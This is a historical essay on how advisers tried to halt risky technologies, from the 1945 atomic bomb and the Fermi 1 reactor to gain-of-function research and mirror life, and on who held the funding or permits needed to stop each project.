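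## Government advisers on weapons, reactors and aircraft, 1945–1973

In a report on the scientists who built the atomic bomb, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ..." *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) reviews their evidence. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill resolved to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

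Langosco accepts only a weaker claim, that advisers need to understand the institutions they are trying to influence. A commenter on the review suggested that advisers who succeed do so because their conclusions happen to fit the interests of the people in power. The report's examples all concern the atomic bomb, and for most of that period very few people could have stopped it. Truman had similar control over the hydrogen bomb. Later American disputes over a reactor, biological weapons, an airliner and missile defense are a better test because different people could stop each project.

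### Divided advice on the atomic bomb

In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee to recommend how the United States should use the atomic bomb. Physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi advised it as a Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on May 31 that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The group rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put American prisoners in the area, and a demonstration could waste the weapon's shock value. On June 6 Stimson told Truman that the committee wanted to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

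Five days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished a report urging the government not to do this. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack might destroy any chance of international control, since other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly prepared and suddenly used such an indiscriminate weapon. It also argued that even if international control was hopeless, the United States should build a bigger lead before revealing the bomb, because an arms race would start in earnest as soon as it did.

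The Franck Report advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the United Nations and the American public approved, the United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The proposal avoided some of the objections to Lawrence's idea, since Japan could not have shot down a plane over an American desert. But Franck and colleagues doubted that even dropping the first bombs on Japan would break its will to fight, so it is hard to see why a demonstration in a desert would. They were better at forecasting the arms race. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

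In its June 16 report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the Scientific Panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed but said it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, even though it had just answered a question about how to end a war. The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on June 21.

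The disagreement made it easier to disregard the Chicago scientists. Stimson's committee could point to an official panel with more famous members, and one of them, Compton, controlled how the rival report arrived. According to the Nuclear Museum, he attached a note criticizing the report for ignoring "the probable net saving of many lives". He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. This argument is serious but untestable. When Franck tried to deliver the report in person, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Stimson may never have seen it.

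United advice would probably have failed too. The committee had made its recommendation before the Chicago report was written, and the eight advisers who agreed with one another in 1949 also failed. There may not even have been a decision for the Chicago scientists to influence. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in deciding to use the bomb, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). If Wellerstein is right, Franck and his colleagues needed to stop a plan already under way, and getting their report to the president might have achieved very little.

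### The Fermi 1 reactor permit

By the mid-1950s, companies needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a nuclear reactor, and the AEC consulted a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In January 1956 a group of electric utilities and manufacturers applied to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. According to *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* (2024), private companies financed the plant, at an estimated cost of $42 million, and the AEC provided another $4.45 million in support.

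Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a reactor that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it uses. It relied on neutrons moving at full speed and was cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The AEC had a small experimental reactor of this kind in Idaho, and part of its core had melted within two seconds during a test in November 1955. The operators knew the test might cause a meltdown, but they did not fully understand why the reactor became unstable.

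On June 6, 1956, the committee found that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" of safe operation at the site, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the official history of early nuclear regulation. The members knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe there, but they wanted more experiments, a stronger case that the building could contain an accident, and faster work on a larger AEC test reactor that could serve as a prototype.

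The members agreed on the letter but disagreed about how worried to be. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was one of the optimists, while some colleagues wanted a full prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks told the AEC that the committee's duty was to take the most conservative position and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept. This division of labor is sensible, but it gives the commissioners a reason to discount the warning, because they know the advisers lean toward caution.

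Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, now chaired the AEC and wanted private industry to develop nuclear power. On June 28 he told a congressional subcommittee that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the committee's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. Strauss was furious. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the report, and it tried to make Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy keep its copy confidential.

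On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray opposed. The company could build the reactor but had to show that it was safe before running it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. He argued that waiting could delay an important program, and that the chances of solving the problems were very good.

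The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had overruled its safety experts, though people often describe the case that way. He told his colleagues a week later that the AEC had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", because it had tied the project to the fast reactor research they wanted. The committee's letter was mostly about operating the reactor, and Brooks had said he did not know whether the AEC should let the company build it. The company had also amended its application in July to include many of the tests the committee had asked for. The committee's advice was therefore followed in part, since it got its experiments but construction went ahead without waiting for the results.

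### What Congress changed in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of holding secret trials and set out to change the law. He wanted to make the safeguards committee a statutory body, have it review every power reactor and publish its reports. He also wanted a public hearing on each application. The AEC objected that publication would make the experts less candid and that compulsory hearings would cause delay.

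Anderson won by attaching his proposals to the Price-Anderson bill, which the AEC and the industry badly wanted. The bill limited companies' liability for nuclear accidents and promised government compensation beyond what private insurers would cover. An AEC study in March 1957 had estimated that the worst accident it considered, at a reactor 30 miles from a major city, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The few experts willing to guess put the chance of a major release of radioactive material somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the bill passed, so the AEC accepted Anderson's amendments.

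Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor after an adverse report from the committee. He said this would "give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. The law made the committee's advice public but left the commissioners free to reject it.

Meanwhile, three labor unions were challenging the Fermi 1 permit. An appeals court sided with them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two. The majority opinion in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) described the safeguards committee's report as "at best noncommittal". It held that the AEC could postpone a definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant, since technical problems might be solved during construction. When it made that finding, the AEC would have to ignore how much money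 the company had spent.

Justice William Douglas did not believe it could. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote in dissent, the momentum would be on its side, and "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The unions' case supports his point, because construction continued during nearly five years of hearings and appeals. But the majority's argument was also reasonable. If a regulator demands full proof of safety before anyone builds a new kind of reactor, it may never get the evidence it needs.

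The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the finished plant under the new rules. Its letter, *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (October 1962), concerned a license to run at up to one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of full power. The committee had asked for a gradual start, among other things, in 1956. By the time the plant ran at higher power, the committee had approved its operation, as it noted in *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969).

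On October 5, 1966, some of the fuel melted. A loose piece of zirconium, part of a lining added as a safety measure, had blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. The operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt. The accident is weak evidence that the AEC should have refused the permit, since the containment worked and the advisers themselves had since approved the plant. But it fits Brooks's 1956 warning that new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype's main purpose was to find them. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good two years later.

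It is hard to show that the 1957 reform changed later decisions. The best-known dispute of the next few years concerned a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault. In 1964 the safeguards committee concluded that the company could build it safely, but the AEC's own staff disagreed, and the company withdrew. The advisers here were less cautious than the regulator, and publishing their advice did not save the project. The reform probably mattered more by giving opponents a hearing and a document to cite, which the unions had lacked in August 1956. Anyone proposing a similar reviewer for AI would have to decide whether publishing its advice is enough or whether to revive Holifield's veto.

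### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons. The Army had spent more than two decades developing ways to spread diseases such as anthrax and tularemia, and it kept stocks of agents at an arsenal in Arkansas. Nixon's order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, ended the offensive program and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The Army then destroyed its stocks.

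Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, not the advisers, asked for the review in the spring of 1969, when chemical and biological weapons were becoming a political liability. A nerve gas test in Utah the year before had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and members of Congress were asking awkward questions. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in May, and several parts of the government contributed to it.

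Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. One of its panels recommended ending the offensive biological weapons program and destroying the stocks. Nixon's science adviser at the time, Lee DuBridge, had signed the majority opinion against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier.

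Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had studied germ weapons policy since spending a summer at the government's arms control agency in 1963. He knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him papers during the review. He argued mainly that developing germ weapons was against American interests. The United States already had nuclear weapons for killing on a large scale, and its work on germ weapons was showing other countries how even a small or poor one could gain that ability cheaply.

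This was much easier for a president to accept than the moral appeal of 1949. Nixon did not need to trust the Soviet Union or believe that an American example would influence it. If someone attacked with germs, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire. Oppenheimer's majority had made a similar argument in 1949, but few people in the Pentagon feared a Soviet monopoly on germs as they had feared one on the hydrogen bomb.

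The Pentagon was divided, however. Laird's civilian analysts thought biological weapons had little military use because they acted slowly, depended on the weather, and left commanders unsure where the disease would spread. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability, arguing that the country needed it to deter a biological attack and to protect itself against surprise. Nixon overruled them fairly easily, since no major war plan depended on the weapons and no large industry made them.

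The American restraint has lasted more than half a century. Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans developing or possessing these weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson, who had at first found that explanation plausible, later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had continued. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the program, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the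 Americans had stopped.

The United States kept to the advice, but the capability still developed elsewhere. Meselson's argument holds up fairly well, because it never depended on Soviet honesty. The treaty holds up less well, because it made cheating illegal without making it easy to detect. Some officials may also have been too slow to suspect cheating.

The scientists deserve part of the credit because they gave Nixon a good reason to abolish the whole biological weapons program. Without them, he might well have chosen something milder, such as promising not to use the weapons first while keeping the stocks. But Laird wanted to change the policy anyway, and Nixon, who was under attack over Vietnam, welcomed an initiative that looked like disarmament.

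### The supersonic airliner

The science advisers lost their next argument, over an American supersonic transport, in the White House but won it in Congress. The airliner would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The government had supported the project since 1963 and was to pay about 90 percent of the cost of Boeing's prototypes. Early in 1969, Nixon's aides asked several groups to review the project, including a panel led by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the Mike device tested in 1952.

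Garwin's panel recommended that the government end its support for the supersonic airliner. It would be extremely noisy near airports, its sonic boom would keep it from flying at full speed over land, and airlines were unlikely to buy enough planes to repay the public investment. Nixon decided in September to continue the support, and the White House kept the panel's report secret. Britain and France were already flying the Concorde, and the Soviet Union had its own supersonic airliner. Supporters argued that without the plane, the United States would lose jobs and its lead in aviation.

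In 1970 Garwin testified against the airliner before Congress. He said he was relying on public information, and he did not disclose the report. He told members that the plane would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. This reversed the usual direction of a bypass, because an adviser took a recommendation for restraint to a different funder after the president had rejected it.

Supporters of the president argued that a president who expects his advisers to testify against him will tell them less and may choose them for their loyalty. Strauss had made a similar point in 1956 when he tried to keep the reactor committee's letter private. Garwin's defenders replied that Congress was paying for the airliner and was entitled to hear from people who understood it. Both arguments have merit, and they help explain why a committee that serves only the president has trouble surviving a public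 dispute.

In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. Supporters tried to revive the project in May and failed. Congress voted without seeing Garwin's report. A court ruled in April that the White House could not automatically withhold it, but the government did not release it until August. Garwin was only one of many opponents. Citizens' groups had campaigned against the sonic boom for years, and some senators objected to subsidizing an airliner. His testimony gave opponents a credible technical case, but the vote might have gone the same way without it.

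The restraint has lasted, since no American-built supersonic airliner has entered service. Europe built the Concorde, but only British Airways and Air France bought it, which suggests that the panel was right about the market.

### Missile defense and the end of the committee

The same people disagreed about missile defense. In January 1967 past and present White House science advisers told President Johnson not to build a defense against a Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with more missiles and decoys. That September his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a smaller system, meant mainly to defend against China. Nixon redesigned it in 1969 to protect American missile silos and renamed it Safeguard.

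Several former presidential advisers then opposed Safeguard in public. When senators asked the Pentagon which outside scientists it had consulted, a senior official named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky testified that he had met the official by chance at an airport and that he opposed the system. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in Safeguard's favor.

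Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to two defensive sites, which they later reduced to one. Nixon's supporters could argue that overruling the scientists had worked, because Safeguard gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, while the scientists could argue that both governments had now accepted their view of missile defense. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

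In January 1973 Nixon accepted the resignations of the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, did not replace them, and abolished the office that supported the committee. The administration described this as a way to shrink the White House staff. The public fights over the airliner and missile defense had already made the committee unwelcome, as had many scientists' opposition to the Vietnam War. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

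### Who held the money or the permit

| Case | Who could stop it | Did the restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | The president and a few officials, in secret | No |
| Fermi 1, 1956 | The AEC, through the permit; private companies paid | In part: more tests and a gradual start, but no delay in construction |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The president | Yes in the United States, while the Soviet program grew |
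| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress, which paid for most of it | Yes in the United States, while Europe built the Concorde |
| Missile defense, 1969–1972 | Congress and the president | In part: one site, then a treaty that lasted 30 years |

None of these advisers could count on getting their way, as Burja and Lerangis say. But the government did what Meselson and Garwin recommended, though neither was a decision-maker. Each had found someone who could stop the project and had other reasons to do so. Even this may give them too much credit. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that historians of science are biased toward putting scientists at the center of their stories.

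Garwin could take his case to Congress only because the airliner needed public money, and Boeing stopped work when that money ended. Representative John Dingell urged Congress to withhold federal funds from the Fermi 1 reactor until its safety problems were solved, but private companies were paying most of the cost, so the only effective way to stop the project was to block its permit. The agency that issued the permit was also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

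## Advice to halt civilian research, 1974–2026

Congress could stop the supersonic airliner because nobody else in the United States would pay for it. Laboratory research is much cheaper, and dozens of laboratories in several countries may be able to do the same risky experiment, each with its own funding. Anyone who wants to stop such an experiment has to persuade the researchers or the agencies that fund them.

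### Recombinant DNA: a seven-month halt

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from two species, join the pieces and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had been planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. Scientists at a 1973 conference then asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

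Berg met with seven other scientists at MIT in April 1974. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in July and asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not have in nature, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They advised only caution about splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, which some laboratories were already doing.

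The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and reporters. Their conclusions, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), allowed most of the work to resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American academic biology, issued similar guidelines, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

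The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. By the test used for the other cases, the advice held, because researchers adopted it and followed it for the seven months Berg's group needed, and nobody is known to have evaded it.

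The halt was easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the experiments yet. The letter's signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and had more to gain than almost anyone from ignoring the halt. The signers had asked for a short wait until a conference, and scientists who waited lost little ground because their competitors were waiting too.

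Nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA in 1974, but Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it as safe. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, though they generally said they would comply.

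Critics objected that the scientists had regulated themselves. Berg and his fellow organizers had limited the Asilomar meeting to safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional safeguards. Public involvement therefore delayed the experiments but did not lead to a ban, which weakens the argument that scientists had to settle the matter among themselves.

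The feared accidents never happened, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. James Watson, who had helped write the letter, came to regret it. But it was worth pausing for seven months to look into a danger that nobody could estimate in 1974. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the halt. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

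### Flu viruses that spread through the air

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the two papers without the details someone would need to repeat the work, because it was worried about terrorism and laboratory accidents. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the advice was not binding, but that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*,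 the journals had agreed in principle to remove the details, but only if the government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers also agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the halt to a year.

The board reversed itself in March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. They had seen new data and heard from flu experts, and NIH explained that the findings were directly useful for work already under way on the virus. Fouchier had also made clear that his altered virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that NIH had arranged the meeting to favor publication.

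The advisers changed their minds after about three months, so nobody had to overrule them. But they got involved only after the viruses existed and many flu scientists had heard the main results, and the government had no workable system for sharing the details selectively. A board that reviewed the experiments before NIH funded them could have asked for changes to the work itself.

In 2014, US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. After these accidents, a group of scientists that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create dangerous new strains. That October, the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily.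 Such research is one type of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities in order to study them.

The pause lasted a little over three years, until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review such projects before funding them. The panel met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years, including new H5N1 work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

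In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On May 5, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his staff 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, called the delay "very disappointing" (Reason, 2025).

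The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research whose results could seriously harm society if the work has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. These include making it more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A new independent body will review borderline projects and advise the agency that would fund them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

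This goes well beyond what Lipsitch and his colleagues asked for in 2014. Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Another biosecurity expert, Gigi Gronvall, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics have good reason to doubt that the government is stopping the most dangerous work. The American Society for Microbiology argued that a prohibition could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

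Restrictions tied to federal funding have never covered every researcher. In 2013 a Chinese team reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. When NIH asked why they had not told it beforehand, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2026 policy would require a university in that position to report the work, because it takes other federal money. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

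Officials can also decide that a project falls outside a restriction. During the 2014 pause, NIH let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partner laboratory in Wuhan continue combining parts of bat coronaviruses, reasoning that these viruses were not known to infect people. NIH later criticized EcoHealth for reporting late that one hybrid had made mice sicker, a criticism EcoHealth disputed. According to NIH, the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

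### The balloon that Harvard never launched

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. In a project called SCoPEx, a Harvard group led by the chemist Frank Keutsch wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee to review the project.

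The Keutsch Group planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. It would have released no particles. *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), by the launch operator, the Swedish Space Corporation, described it as a test of steering, power, navigation and communications. But the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The committee then advised holding public discussions in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, and expected this to delay the flight until 2022, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The group accepted the advice.

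The flight never took place. Keutsch's team announced in August 2023 that it intended to suspend the experiment, and canceled the project in March 2024. Keutsch told reporters it was time "to focus on other innovative research avenues", Scientific American reported. On the same day, the committee published its final report, with advice on how to proceed if anyone revived the experiment, according to The Harvard Crimson.

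The committee recommended delaying the SCoPEx test flight, which was then cancelled, but it was probably only partly responsible for the delay or the cancellation. The Swedish Space Corporation, which controlled the launch site, called off the flight under pressure from the Saami Council. Many opponents did not want the consultation that the committee recommended. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* argued that no amount of engagement could resolve the risks and called for a permanent global halt. SCoPEx was more or less permanently halted, although the test flight was about as risky as any other scientific balloon flight.

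The halt affected only the group that had asked for advice, and its experiment, SCoPEx, never flew. In 2022, while SCoPEx was waiting, the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released balloons containing a little sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking any advisory committee. He had no instruments to measure the effect, so scientists learned almost nothing from these first balloons. He then started a company to sell "cooling credits", and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

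### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Immune defenses depend heavily on molecular shape and might not recognize the bacterium properly. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognize it either, so it could spread through people, crops and soil with little to stop it.

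Nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in November, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years. Some scientists had begun working toward one. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists had warned of the danger as early as 1992, with little effect.

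According to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the recent inquiry began when someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, suggested looking into the risks of mirror life, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt started reading about them. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked toward mirror bacteria, among them Kate Adamala, a recipient of the 2019 grant. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because, as JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* explains, such molecules can make longer-lasting drugs and do not directly lead to a living organism.

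Adamala later said that virtually everyone interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists discussed the problem in Paris in June 2025, and many of them thought self-regulation would not be enough. Others met at Asilomar, in Manchester and in Washington that year. Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy in November 2025, announced they would not support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

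Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. Germany's biological safety committee examined the scientists' analysis in 2025 and agreed with its main findings, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). The American policy of July 2026 has the most force because it prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban is one line in a footnote and, like the rest of the policy, does not cover private money.

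David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that some existing antibiotics would still work and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Researchers can test much of this with mirror molecules, without making anything alive. If Perrin is right, researchers will have lost little by halting, since drug makers can already produce mirror molecules by ordinary chemistry.

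Scientists find it much harder to agree on how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the structure that builds proteins in cells. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made one, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, thinks the line should be well short of a mirror bacterium, so that a small violation would not put the world at risk. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), published by the Geneva foundation GESDA, reports that GESDA's Gérard Escher prefers a few narrow bans to a broad framework.

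### One scientist who went ahead

Gene-edited babies were born even though nearly all experts in the field had agreed that it should not happen yet. CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012, made it fairly cheap to change an embryo's DNA, and the child could pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee advised limiting human genome editing to medical reasons and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). That December an international summit of scientists declared it irresponsible to go ahead with such changes before the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

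In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally and found that he had forged ethical review documents.

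He Jiankui needed only a small team, some willing couples and a fertility clinic. China had guidelines against what he did, but they carried no serious penalty. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some urged him not to do it, but none raised the alarm publicly. The 1974 halt was much easier to police informally because the few people able to break it mostly knew one another and had helped design it.

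The advice still had value despite this case. Most scientists followed it, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. But the pressure to pursue embryo editing continues. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The same year, three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year international moratorium, according to Telegraft Hub's *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025).

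### Whether it is easier to stop early

Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, argue that mirror life gives governments a chance at prevention that they missed with nuclear weapons, because talks on nuclear control began only after Hiroshima. They are optimistic because nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet and nobody would gain much by making one.

Scientists have found it easy to renounce mirror bacteria, probably more because they had little to lose than because nobody could make them yet. They were giving up an interesting challenge and some grant money. Nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949 either, and the advice against it still failed, because officials feared what a rival could do with one. Nixon gave up biological weapons that the Army already had, partly because they were of little use to it. These cases are discouraging for advisers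 on AI, because the next model may be only months away and worth billions of dollars.

Stopping early still has advantages. Adamala and her colleagues could change direction before they had a company or a career's work to defend. It would also be hard for one person to do now what He Jiankui did in 2018. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to speed up the creation of mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. But the cost is likely to fall as chemists learn to make larger mirror molecules and biologists get closer to building an ordinary cell from scratch. A single defector working on mirror life could also do far more damage than He did, because an escaped organism might be impossible to recall.

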